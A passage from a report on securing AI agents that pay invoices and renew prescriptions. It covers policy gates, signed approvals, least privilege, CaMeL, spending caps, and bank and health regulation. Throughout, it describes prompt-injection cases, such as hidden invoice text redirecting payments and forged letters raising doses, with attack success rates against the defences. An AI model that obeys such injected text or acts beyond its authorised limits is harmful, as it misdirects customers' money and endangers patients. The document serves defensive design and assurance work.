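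7. Read-back: the gate finds the entry in the ledger, and only then tells the model that the bill is paid.
8. Log: it stores the request, the version of each rule, the data the rules used, the owner's release and the ledger reference.

Between steps 5 and 6, a hijacked agent might try to swap the recipient. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) prevents this by computing a code from the whole request with a secret key that the agent doesn't have. The executing program recomputes the code just before it acts, and refuses if the request has changed or the approval has already been used. European payment codes do the same for the amount and the payee, but SecureClaw's code covers every field and works for any tool. In Ma and Schmid's tests, the executing program rejected all 25 attempts to forge, alter or reuse an approval and accepted all four legitimate requests.

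Step 6 also needs protection against repeats. If a payment times out and the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice, so Tang and colleagues recommend a unique key for each payment that lets the bank recognise the second request as a copy. They say step 7 is the one people skip. If an agent tells a customer that her payment plan is set before the bank's system has accepted it, the agent has misled her, even if the system accepts the plan a minute later.

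None of the eight steps checks whether the joiner has finished the work. The owner might know, which is a good reason to send her the large payments for approval.

### A medication renewal, step by step

The gate for the lisinopril renewal starts with the same identity and permission checks. It then needs medical ones:

| Check | What the code compares | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patient match | The patient in the order with the patient who sent the message | Refuse |
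| Permitted drug | The drug with the clinic's list of drugs the agent may renew | Send to the physician |
| Dose unchanged | The dose and frequency with the last order a physician signed | Send to the physician |
| Interactions | The drug with the patient's current medications, allergies and recent results | Send to the physician |
| Read-back | The order in the record with the order the gate allowed | Alert staff |

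The dose check would stop the 40 mg renewal in the forged-letter example, because the last signed order is for 10 mg.

Renewing a drug the patient already takes still requires an interaction check, because her other treatment may have changed. If another clinic has since started her on spironolactone, which like lisinopril raises potassium, the same 10 mg of lisinopril could now be dangerous. The check can miss interactions with drugs that aren't on her medication list, which may not include the ibuprofen she buys at a supermarket. It also can't detect that she has begun to feel faint, so a renewal that passes every check may still be medically wrong.

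### Least privilege in practice

Least privilege limits which calls an agent can make, so a narrow credential still protects the bank account or patient record if the gate that checks each call has a bug. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), agents typically have access to every tool, whether or not the current task needs it.

As one remedy, Tang and colleagues describe short-lived tokens that each give one agent, acting for one user, a set of permissions for one session. Anyone who steals a token has little time to use it. But cancelling a token doesn't stop calls already under way, so the bank also needs to limit how fast the agent can make them.

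SMART on FHIR is a standard for giving apps narrow permissions to health records by attaching scopes to their credentials. As HL7's *App Launch* explains, a scope specifies whose data the app can reach, which type of resource it can use, and which operations it can perform, with one letter each for create, read, update, delete and search. The scope `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` lets an agent read and search one patient's medication orders, and `patient/MedicationRequest.crs` also lets it create them. Replacing `patient/` with `user/` extends either scope to the medication orders of every patient whose records the clinician can access.

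Scopes are useful but coarse. In HL7's example, an app that needs to add blood pressure readings gets permission to add any observation. An agent with permission to create medication orders can likewise order any drug at any dose, so the clinic still needs the gate. The standard has a syntax for finer limits, such as laboratory results only, but HL7 is still seeking agreement on which of these limits servers should commonly support. HL7's *US Core SMART Scopes*, a draft of the American FHIR rules, requires servers to support some finer scopes and tells developers to follow least privilege. A wildcard scope such as `patient/*.cruds` goes against least privilege because it covers every type of data about the patient that the server offers now or adds later.

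Restricted access can also mislead the agent. A server may leave out results that the user isn't allowed to see and still report that the search succeeded. Neither the model nor the gate can safely treat an empty allergy search as proof that the patient has no allergies.

A server that grants a single-patient scope has to fix which patient the session covers. If the clinic's agent opens a new session for each portal message, one patient's message can't make the agent change another patient's chart or list everyone with HIV. The equivalent at a bank is a ring-fenced account with a small balance, like Robinhood's for trading. The balance limits the loss even if the gate miscalculates the day's total payments.

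The bank can also separate reading invoices from proposing payments. One agent opens the invoice but has no payment tool, while another can propose payments but never sees the invoice's text. An instruction hidden in the invoice then reaches only the agent that can't pay. But the second agent still has to get the account number from the first.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes CaMeL, a system designed to prevent prompt injection. CaMeL builds on an earlier proposal by the software developer Simon Willison, who explains both in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In Willison's proposal, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools. It never reads outside text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The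 privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name, without seeing them.

CaMeL has the privileged model write its plan as a short program, based only on the user's request. For the joiner's bill, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_file("joiner-invoice.pdf")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", invoice)
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", invoice)
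send_payment(to=account, amount=amount)
```

Hidden text in the invoice can't add a line to the program, because the program is written before anything opens the file. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) says that in this kind of design an injection "can only make an answer wrong". The account number is one of those answers, so hidden text could still change it.

CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from a tagged value inherit the tag, so the interpreter can trace the account number to the invoice. Before running the last line, it checks whether a policy allows a payment to that number. A bank could allow the payment if the number belongs to a saved payee and otherwise ask the owner.

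The tags have to follow decisions as well as data. Suppose a plan sends one message if a patient's notes mention HIV and another if they don't. Neither message contains any text from the notes, but anyone who sees which one was sent learns whether the notes mention HIV. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags that follow only data can miss this kind of leak.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in its main configuration, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Across six model configurations, the drop in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points, and successful attacks fell to zero for some models. In a rerun with the small model GPT-4o-mini, *AgentSys* (2026) found no successful attacks, but CaMeL completed only 30% of tasks, down from 64%. A weak model probably struggles to write a correct program for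 data it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the planner needs the format of each tool's output in advance. Developers can document the formats once for each set of tools, so this requirement adds only modest work.

A plan made in advance is a bigger problem when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks of this kind. For example, the agent may reach a checkout page and learn it has to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four main models.

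Li and colleagues designed every task to require replanning and told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so that result is weaker evidence against CaMeL than it appears. But only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, so CaMeL's 77% on AgentDojo probably overstates how well it would handle varied work. A fixed plan suits paying a named bill but not settling a disputed invoice, where the next step depends on the supplier's reply.

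### A zero-trust design for healthcare agents

Zero trust is a security approach in which a program does not get access merely because it runs inside the organisation's network. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) applies it to nine agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. Maiti is an executive at the healthcare technology firm Commure and runs a security company.

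The design has four layers:

- A sandbox separates each agent from the machine it runs on.
- A neighbouring program holds the passwords and keys and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never has them.
- Network rules let each agent contact only the addresses on its list.
- Labels tell the model which text comes from a trusted source and which doesn't.

Maiti calls the labels the most brittle layer because they work only if the model follows them. The other three layers don't depend on what the model does.

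The reported measurements concern the security of the machines. An audit on 11 March found 12 keys and other credentials exposed in one agent's settings file, a cloud key exposed on another machine, and two credential files that any program on their machines could read. The company fixed these four serious problems the same day. Six of the nine machines had no findings above low severity.

Maiti also claims that the design covers nine of eleven attack patterns from an earlier study, but this figure comes from matching each pattern to a layer that should stop it, not from running the attacks. More importantly, the nine agents had not yet been moved to the full design. They had the labelling rules, and their machines had firewalls and better logs, but they still lacked the sandbox, the key-holding program and the strict network lists. Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, although the dated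 stages in the paper span about five weeks.

It therefore offers a sensible design and good evidence that real agents leave keys exposed. It doesn't show how often the design would stop an injection, and the published network lists are for agents that do development, operations and security work, not for agents that write orders. The auditor was itself an AI agent with remote access to all nine machines, and Maiti acknowledges that this made it the most valuable target.

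### The most a capped agent can lose

Suppose a bank limits an agent's payments to €1,000 a day, and someone notices the theft and stops the agent after two days. The direct loss is at most €2,000. In general, for a daily cap *C* and a detection time of *D* days,

loss ≤ *C* × *D*.

This bound doesn't depend on how often injections succeed, so the bank can rely on it without knowing how well its model resists them. It does depend on some details:

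- The cap has to cover the total for the day. If the gate checks only individual payments against a £1,000 limit, an agent can pay £1,840 as two payments of £920.
- The day has to be a rolling 24 hours. If the cap resets at midnight, a theft that starts at 11 p.m. on Monday and ends 48 hours later falls on three calendar days, and the loss can reach €3,000.
- The cap has to apply to every route out of the account, including card purchases and standing orders.
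- The bound is per account. If one injection works on 400 customers, the bank faces a loss of up to €800,000.

Detection time is harder to control than the cap. A thief who takes €20 a day may go unnoticed for 200 days and collect €4,000, twice as much as one who takes the daily maximum and is caught in two days. Alerting the customer to every payment, however small, might therefore reduce losses more than lowering the cap.

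### What a spending cap misses

A cap on payments does not stop an agent from disclosing data. In one of Ma and Schmid's tests, 94% of 496 attacks leaked private information from an agent with no defence. With Faramesh, a defence that checks an agent's actions before they run, the leak rate was still 94%, because the agent had already read the data and could pass it on in a message or an answer. SecureClaw reduced the rate to 3% by storing the sensitive text elsewhere and giving the agent a reference number and a short summary. An agent that files bank statements could work this way, but one that has to explain a statement to the customer needs to read more than the summary.

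An attacker can get around the cap if the agent changes a customer's contact details. If the agent replaces the customer's phone number with the attacker's, the bank may send the customer's security codes to the attacker, who can then log in as the customer. The agent's €1,000 limit no longer applies. A new phone number therefore needs checks as strict as those for a new payee. The gate could also confirm the change through the old number and wait a day before using the new one.

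A cap on amounts can limit losses from a bank account, but it can't limit the harm from a wrong allergy entry. An agent can delete a penicillin allergy with one small write, and the harm may come months later when another physician prescribes the drug. A clinic could limit the agent to ten changes a day, but any of them could be fatal. It would be safer to let the agent propose allergy changes but never make them.

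### Undoing a payment and correcting a record

Tang and colleagues recommend ranking an agent's actions by how much damage they can do and how easily someone can undo them. Low-stakes, reversible actions can run without approval from the start, while a person initially commits each irreversible action. Payments and record entries present different difficulties under these criteria.

A stolen payment may be impossible to recover, especially if the thief has already moved the money, but the damage is easy to measure. If €2,000 can't be recovered, the customer's bank can pay her that amount, which leaves her roughly where she started.

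Correcting a record is technically easier, since a physician can change 40 mg back to 10 mg. But by then a pharmacist may have dispensed the tablets, another hospital may have copied the medication list, and an agent may have repeated the dose in three later notes. The correction doesn't automatically reach any of them. Someone has to find everyone who relied on the false entry, which is possible only if the system logs who read it. Neither a correction nor a payment can undo an injury the wrong dose has already caused, such as a hip the patient broke when she fainted.

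A false entry in a patient record is harmless until somebody acts on it, so a clinic has time to catch it. The clinic could hold an agent's orders for an hour before sending them to the pharmacy, or mark new entries as unconfirmed until a clinician has seen them. A bank can similarly delay the first payment to a new payee. Delays are a poor choice for urgent treatment, so a clinic would have to limit them to routine renewals.

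### Bad rules, lost tasks and permitted harm

Code enforces a rule reliably even when the rule is wrong. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn companies' written policies into rules for a gate. The instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked even the lookups needed for authentication, so no customer could have got past that step. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. The team then replayed recorded conversations through the rules and found another that had passed those checks but would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in conversations that had gone well.

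A bank could test new rules the same way on last month's payments. Replaying legitimate payments reveals rules that are too strict, but the bank would have to add some attacks to find rules that are too loose, because nothing in an ordinary month may test them.

Even correct rules can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate built by Yu and colleagues let the agent pay only accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history. No attacker received any money in 288 attempts, but the gate also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

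To let agents complete more tasks, *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) accepts values from a source the user named, provided the system can verify that source. If the owner asks the agent to pay the invoice the joiner emailed, an account number sent from the joiner's verified address passes, even if a criminal has broken into his mailbox and sent it.

| Defence | Test | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Who ran the test |
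|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 64%, 30% | 31%, 0% | *AgentSys* |
| CaMeL, with GPT-4o | AgentDyn | 53%, 0% | 38%, 0% | Li and colleagues |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo, banking only | 79%, 71% | 47%, 0% | Yu and colleagues |
| SecureClaw | AgentDojo | 70%, 61% | 31%, 0.6% | Ma and Schmid |
| ROPE | AgentDyn | 47%, 37% | 50%, 0.3% | Ma and colleagues |

The rows use different tasks and models, so they don't give a ranking. The last three figures come from the defences' own developers, but they show losses of about ten percentage points or less, which many banks would accept. A real gate could lose fewer by asking the customer about a new payee, as in the invoice example, instead of refusing. These questions take some of her attention, and *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends a fixed limit on how many approvals an agent can request.

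Some harmful actions will always fall within the rules. In 8 of the 288 attempts on the NOMOS gate, the agent followed the injection and sent the money to a payee already in the account's history, which the policy allowed. Four of 629 AgentDojo attacks beat SecureClaw, and all four also used permitted actions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* found that 2 of 156 attacks passed its strictest gate with one small model and 12 of 156 with another. All 14 belonged to the same task, in which the attacker falsified the content of a report.

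A gate can't stop harmful actions that its rules permit, but it still makes the problem smaller. The choice of model changed how often the attack on the report succeeded, but not which attacks could pass the gate. An institution that knows which harmful actions its rules permit can direct its reviewers to those. At a bank, a misdirected payment to a known payee is usually just a nuisance, since the customer already deals with the payee. The problem is harder for clinics, because renewing the usual dose for a patient who should have stopped the drug breaks no rule but may injure her.

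A gate also protects only the routes that pass through it. Positive Security's attack ran code in the customer's own browser session, so a gate on the assistant's tool calls would not have intercepted the requests. Ma and Schmid consider this kind of false assurance the main risk of deploying their system. A bank can reduce this risk by listing every interface that can move money and enforcing the limits in the payment service, where a request from a hijacked web page goes through the same checks as one from the agent.

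## How banks show that an agent is safe enough

Before a bank lets an agent pay invoices, it has to decide that the agent is safe enough. Assurance is the evidence and review that the bank uses to justify that decision to itself and its supervisors. In 2026, American, British and Singaporean supervisors all published material that covers AI agents, but most of it is advice. The laws that bind banks are mostly older and don't mention agents, and they often leave it unclear who bears the loss when an agent pays the wrong person.

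### Assurance, compliance and security testing

A bank can comply with the rules and still have an unsafe agent, because the rules may not cover what makes it unsafe. Security testers attack the agent to find weaknesses, but their results hold only for the version they attacked and the methods they tried. The testers don't usually measure how often the agent misreads a genuine invoice, or whether customers read the payment screen before they tap to approve.

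Assurance uses compliance checks and security tests to support a specific claim, such as "this agent can't cost a customer more than £1,000 before someone stops it". People who didn't build the agent then look for faults in the claim.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, defines assurance more narrowly in its November framework for examiners, as evidence that an agent's controls "continue to operate effectively" (OCC, 2026). This evidence comes from testing, documentation, supplier checks and internal audit. The word "continue" matters because a test report from March is little evidence of how the agent behaves in September if the supplier replaced the model in June.

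### Model risk management

Banks already have a method for checking software that makes estimates. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. The bank lists the model in an inventory, with its owner and purpose. Before anyone relies on the model, staff who didn't develop it validate it by checking whether the method makes sense and comparing its predictions with what past borrowers did. The bank then monitors its predictions. If the model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default and 5% do, somebody investigates. American supervisors set out this approach in 2011, in guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

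The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer FDIC replaced the model risk guidance SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. The replacement keeps validation and monitoring but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance is advisory, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it.

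Agents would fit the guidance badly even without the exclusion. The guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates, whereas an invoice agent produces a request to pay someone. The definition also leaves out deterministic, rule-based software, so the guidance would cover neither the agent nor a policy gate that limits it.

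Validation also relies on the software staying the same after the test. If a bank rents its agent's model, the supplier may update it, and the new version may process the same invoice differently. The bank can ask for a fixed version, but suppliers retire old versions, and the bank could miss an update that improves resistance to prompt injection. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises in its November framework that validating such systems at a single point in time may be insufficient.

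Even if its model doesn't change, an agent acts on text that the bank doesn't control. A model that predicts loan defaults takes a fixed set of fields, such as income and debts, and validators can test the full range of each, but an agent may read an invoice that contains any sentence at all. A correct result is also harder to define for an agent, because it can make ten tool calls and reach the right balance by a route nobody authorised, as some agents did in Bank-World.

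Tests can put an upper limit on an agent's error rate in ordinary work. If an agent handles *n* representative invoices without a mistake, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 invoices without a mistake, since an agent that errs once in a thousand would manage that only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000). After a model update, the bank has to start counting again unless it can show that the change made no difference. The calculation doesn't cover attackers, because they send the invoice most likely to fool the agent rather than a representative one.

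### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November by issuing the framework for examiners in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the American government's new term for AI in general, so the framework covers even an ordinary invoice assistant. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do and creates no requirements. Steptoe notes that banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it.

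The OCC's framework is much more specific about agents than the April guidance. It bases risk on what an agent can do and who oversees it. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text inside the bank. The framework assigns each use to one of four tiers based on factors such as reversibility, autonomy and customer impact. An agent that pays invoices without review would probably fall near the top, and one that prepares them for the owner to approve somewhat lower.

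The OCC's AI supervisory framework also discusses prompt injection. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the framework's suggested controls for agents, including least privilege, rate limits and kill switches. The firm expects examiners to pay closer attention to payment agents. According to the framework, oversight may not work if reviewers have to approve too many actions too quickly.

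Two of the OCC's points go beyond ordinary software controls. First, it suggests that banks state an agent's limits in terms they can test, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Any action outside those limits may count as a control failure, even if it looks reasonable. By that standard, an agent that pays the joiner's genuine bill without the owner's approval has failed.

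An agent can run normally while it makes harmful payments, as the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains, so monitoring that detects only crashes would miss them. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that monitoring may also cover rare events that could do serious harm. Averages can hide these events, because an agent that pays 9,999 of 10,000 invoices correctly has an excellent average even if the remaining payment sends £40,000 to a criminal.

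Most of these summaries were written by law firms that sell advice on preparing for examinations, so they have a reason to treat a voluntary framework as something banks had better follow. Still, a bank would be unwise to ignore questions that its examiner may ask.

### Britain and Singapore

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in November. It is aimed at technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. It focuses mainly on agents that move money, borrow or invest instead of just giving information, according to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. Firms have to work out which of these activities require the FCA's authorisation. A product that doesn't need authorisation at launch may need it later, for example if an assistant that only explained bills starts paying them.

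In October, PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, and accountability. The plans follow the Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance. The review found that about a fifth of British adults may be likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they set, according to Mondaq's *FCA Publishes Outcome Of Mills Review On AI-driven Change*.

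The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to every financial institution. They also cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions should have an AI inventory and a way to assess risks by October 2027. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that expectations on testing, monitoring and human control follow a year later. Basic policies are enough for a bank that only uses AI to draft emails, but an agent that can pay the wrong person needs stricter controls.

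The long transition gives banks time to build the tests, but customers may be using payment agents well before October 2028. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful. MAS's 2025 consultation paper named prompt injection as a new danger, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes an industry white paper, published with MAS in July, that proposes safeguards to operate while an agent is acting. The white paper is a proposal from MAS and the firms involved, not a rule.

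### DORA, suppliers and payment security

European law is stricter about technology in general. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to manage the risks of their IT systems, report major incidents, test their defences, and keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers. Selected institutions must also have testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years.

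DORA addresses the supplier problem fairly well. If an agent supports an important function, the bank's contract must give it rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank needs a plan for leaving the supplier. The bank also has to test and approve changes to its systems, which it can't do if the supplier updates the model without notice. DORA's attack tests suit agents less well, because they may be three years apart and a supplier may replace the model several times in between. DORA also deals mainly with systems that fail or are broken into, rather than with a working agent that misreads 300 invoices, although a bank might still have to report the wrong payments as an incident.

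American rules on suppliers are only guidance, and supervisors have proposed loosening it. They want to replace their 2023 text because banks applied it too broadly, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. The proposal accepts that some risk will remain and lets banks match their checks to the risk of each supplier. This is sensible for suppliers such as office cleaners, but it also leaves the bank to decide how much checking is enough for the supplier of a payment agent's model. The bank remains responsible, and Greenberg Traurig notes that this includes AI from a supplier's own supplier, with which the bank may have no contract.

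Payment security rules limit autonomy more directly, because European and British customers generally have to authenticate each online payment. Exceptions cover very small sums, payees on a trusted list that the customer has authenticated, and repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. The joiner's bills vary, and £1,840 is too large for the small-sum exception. The owner would generally have to add him to her trusted list before the agent could pay him without her authenticating the payment.

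The rules therefore keep most payments by an invoice agent at level 3 (a prepared action), although the legislators weren't thinking of agents. The Mills Review found that Britain's payment rules assume a person approves each transaction, according to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026). GoCardless, a payment company, wants agents to make payments, so it has an interest in changing the rules.

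| Text | Force | Agents and prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Advice | Excludes agents |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Advice to examiners | Covers both |
| FCA's page on agents, November 2026 | Guidance on expectations | Covers agents |
| MAS guidelines, October 2026 | Supervisory expectations, from October 2027 | Cover agents; the 2025 consultation named prompt injection |
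| DORA | Binding EU law | Names neither |
| European and British payment security rules | Binding | Name neither |

### Whether existing rules are enough

Those who think existing rules suffice argue that the law addresses harm regardless of the tool that caused it. If a bank pays the wrong account, it has the same duties whether a clerk or an agent entered the number. Rules written for today's agents could also be out of date within a year. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects banks' other risk-management practices to support their use of agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, likewise argues that banks must still address the risks the April guidance leaves out.

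Critics reply that a general duty doesn't tell a bank what to do. Another American Banker piece, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers have to sort out many concerns about agents on their own. The OCC's November framework has since addressed some of these concerns, but it sets no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier. Two banks could both truthfully tell an examiner that they had tested their agents, even if one used 50 invoices and the other used 3,000.

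The first view is right that a bank can't excuse a bad payment by blaming the model, but it is less convincing about how a bank can prove that an agent is safe enough. Supervisors could close much of that gap without new legislation by publishing a standard set of tests and the results they expect from a payment agent. The FCA has promised examples of good and poor practice, which might be a start. A bank still can't decide alone who bears a loss, because that depends on the customer's legal rights and on other companies.

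### Who bears the loss when an agent pays the wrong person

Payment law separates unauthorised payments, which the customer didn't agree to, from payments that a criminal tricked her into authorising. A payment that a thief makes with a stolen login is unauthorised, but one that the customer approves to the account on a forged invoice is authorised.

In Britain, a bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. If the customer denies authorising it, the bank has to prove that she did, and a record that someone used her login isn't necessarily enough. Since October 2024, banks also have to refund most people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. Both protections cover very small businesses as well as consumers, so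 the joiner's customer would probably get her £1,840 back if the invoice was forged.

The EU has similar rules on unauthorised payments but no general refund for people who were tricked into paying. The payment regulation that EU legislators agreed on in November 2025 adds refunds for some cases in which a fraudster posed as the customer's own bank, but these wouldn't cover a forged invoice.

American consumers have less protection against scams. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E, a consumer who promptly reports a stolen card or login generally loses at most $50. If she was tricked into sending the money herself, the bank usually doesn't have to refund her. These rules don't cover business accounts. A small American firm may have to bear the loss from even an unauthorised transfer if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure they had agreed on.

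Agents complicate both categories. Regulation E has an exception for cases where the consumer gave someone else access to her account. If she gives her card and PIN to a relative who takes more than she allowed, the bank can treat the withdrawals as authorised until she tells it that the relative may no longer make them. A customer who gives an outside agent her password is in a similar position. But the exception applies to access given to a "person", which means a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but the company that runs it is an organisation, so a court might have to decide whether the customer gave the password to the company.

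Wells Fargo's terms treat every payment an agent starts as authorised by the customer, probably to avoid that argument. The terms may achieve less than they appear to. American law doesn't let consumers sign away their rights under the Act, so the bank's terms can't change whether a payment was unauthorised under it.

In Britain, the hardest case is an agent that is deceived while nobody is watching. Suppose a customer lets her agent pay bills up to a limit without asking, and hidden text in an invoice makes it send a payment within that limit to a criminal. The bank could argue that she authorised such payments in advance, and that the refund for tricked customers doesn't apply because the criminal tricked the software and not her. She would reply that she never agreed to pay a criminal. Her claim is stronger if the payment broke another of her limits, such as a ban on new payees.

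Liability is also hard to assign when the bank's own assistant makes an ordinary mistake. British banks are generally not liable if they paid the account number the customer gave them. That rule doesn't account for the possibility that the bank's software might misread the number on an invoice and fill it in for the customer.

| What happened | Britain, consumer or very small firm | United States, consumer |
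|---|---|---|
| Thief used a stolen login | Bank, unless she was grossly negligent | Mostly the bank, if she reports it promptly |
| Customer released a payment on a forged invoice | Usually the two banks, up to £85,000 | Usually the customer |
| Outside agent with her password exceeded her instructions | Unsettled | Possibly the customer, until she tells the bank to stop |
| Bank's own agent filled in a wrong number and she released it | Unsettled | Unsettled, though she can ask the bank to investigate an error |

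None of these rules makes the agent's developer pay. A bank that buys an agent can use the contract to assign liability for errors, and the National Law Review lists this among the points the OCC encourages banks to consider. When a customer chooses an outside agent, the bank may have no contract with its developer. Bank of America is working on liability rules with agent developers to fill this gap.

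Such an agreement could, for example, require the developer to pay if its agent ignored the customer's limit, and the bank to pay if the bank ignored a warning sign. It would work only if both companies kept records showing which had happened. It also wouldn't bind developers who didn't join, or reduce the customer's existing legal rights. Britain's government plans to consult on legal liability when agents make transactions, according to GoCardless, so legislation there may eventually settle some of these questions.

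### An evidence file for the invoice-paying agent

Suppose a bank's assistant reads invoices, pays saved payees up to £500 a day, and prepares all other payments for the owner to approve. The following file covers the OCC's themes and the weaknesses that the tests and attacks have exposed, though no supervisor prescribes it.

| Part of the file | What it contains | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
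| Purpose and limits | Which accounts it may use, what it may pay without asking, and what it may never do, such as add a payee or change a phone number | A tool or permission changes |
| Inventory entry | Model version, suppliers, credential, responsible manager, and who can switch the agent off | Any of these changes |
| Largest loss | Daily cap multiplied by the measured detection time, for one customer and for all customers at once | The cap or the alerts change |
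| Ordinary accuracy | Results on about 3,000 representative invoices, checked against the correct payee and amount | The model or its instructions change |
| Attacks | Hidden text, altered account numbers and one-cent transfers, with the policy gate on and off | The same, or a new attack appears |
| Human check | Share of planted wrong payments that volunteers stop in a test version of the app | The approval screen changes |
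| Supplier contract | Notice of model changes, incident reports, audit rights, and who pays for errors | The contract or supplier changes |
| Records | A sample of payments that an auditor can reconstruct from request to ledger | Every month |
| Stopping and repair | A timed drill in which staff stop the agent, find the affected customers and refund them | Every year |

Some of this is ordinary record-keeping, which is easier than the parts that need measurement. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports similar record-keeping advice from the law firm Polsinelli, which tells banks to start by documenting what each tool may do, what data it can reach and who can shut it down.

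Banks should run the attack tests both with the gate on, to see whether money can leave the account, and with it off, to see how much they depend on the gate. If an update raises the attacks' success rate without the gate from 1% to 10%, customers may not have lost anything yet, but a bug in the gate has become much more dangerous.

A bank's records must be good enough to settle a dispute. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* recommends keeping enough to reconstruct significant actions. For a payment, the bank needs the invoice as the model read it, the owner's request, the rules the gate applied, and the time of any approval. It should also keep what the owner's phone displayed when she tapped to approve, because a British bank that has to prove she authorised the payment will otherwise have only a log entry.

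Finally, the file needs a decision by a named executive who can refuse approval. She should state which risks remain and why the bank accepts them. For instance, she might accept that the agent will occasionally pay the wrong saved payee, because the cap keeps the loss to £500 a day and the bank will refund it. The same evidence wouldn't justify a cap of £5,000. Her approval should lapse when the evidence no longer applies. If the supplier replaces the model, the agent should go back to preparing every payment for the owner to approve until the bank has repeated the tests.

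## How health systems show that an agent is safe enough

A health system needs stronger evidence than a bank does before it lets an agent act alone, because it can't reverse an injury the way a bank can refund a bad payment. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is one of the fullest public attempts to gather that evidence. The state has published its agreement with Doctronic, which supplies the software, along with early results and its replies to critics. In the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended. That rate is promising, but it doesn't measure how the patients fared.

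### What Utah's agreement permits

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in the title, lets Doctronic's software authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents. The state's licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice and not to discipline the clinician whose name appears on the prescription, as long as she only lends her name and has no direct contact with the patient.

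These promises cover only renewals. Federal law and the rules on privacy and cybersecurity still apply, and a patient who is harmed can still sue. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, for up to 12 more. Counted from the signatures, the first term ended in October 2026. Either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

Utah exempts Doctronic's software from the requirement that telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients. This could make a lawsuit harder. Doctronic has promised to log every decision for review, but a patient who faints after a prescription renewal may still have trouble getting a copy of what she told the software.

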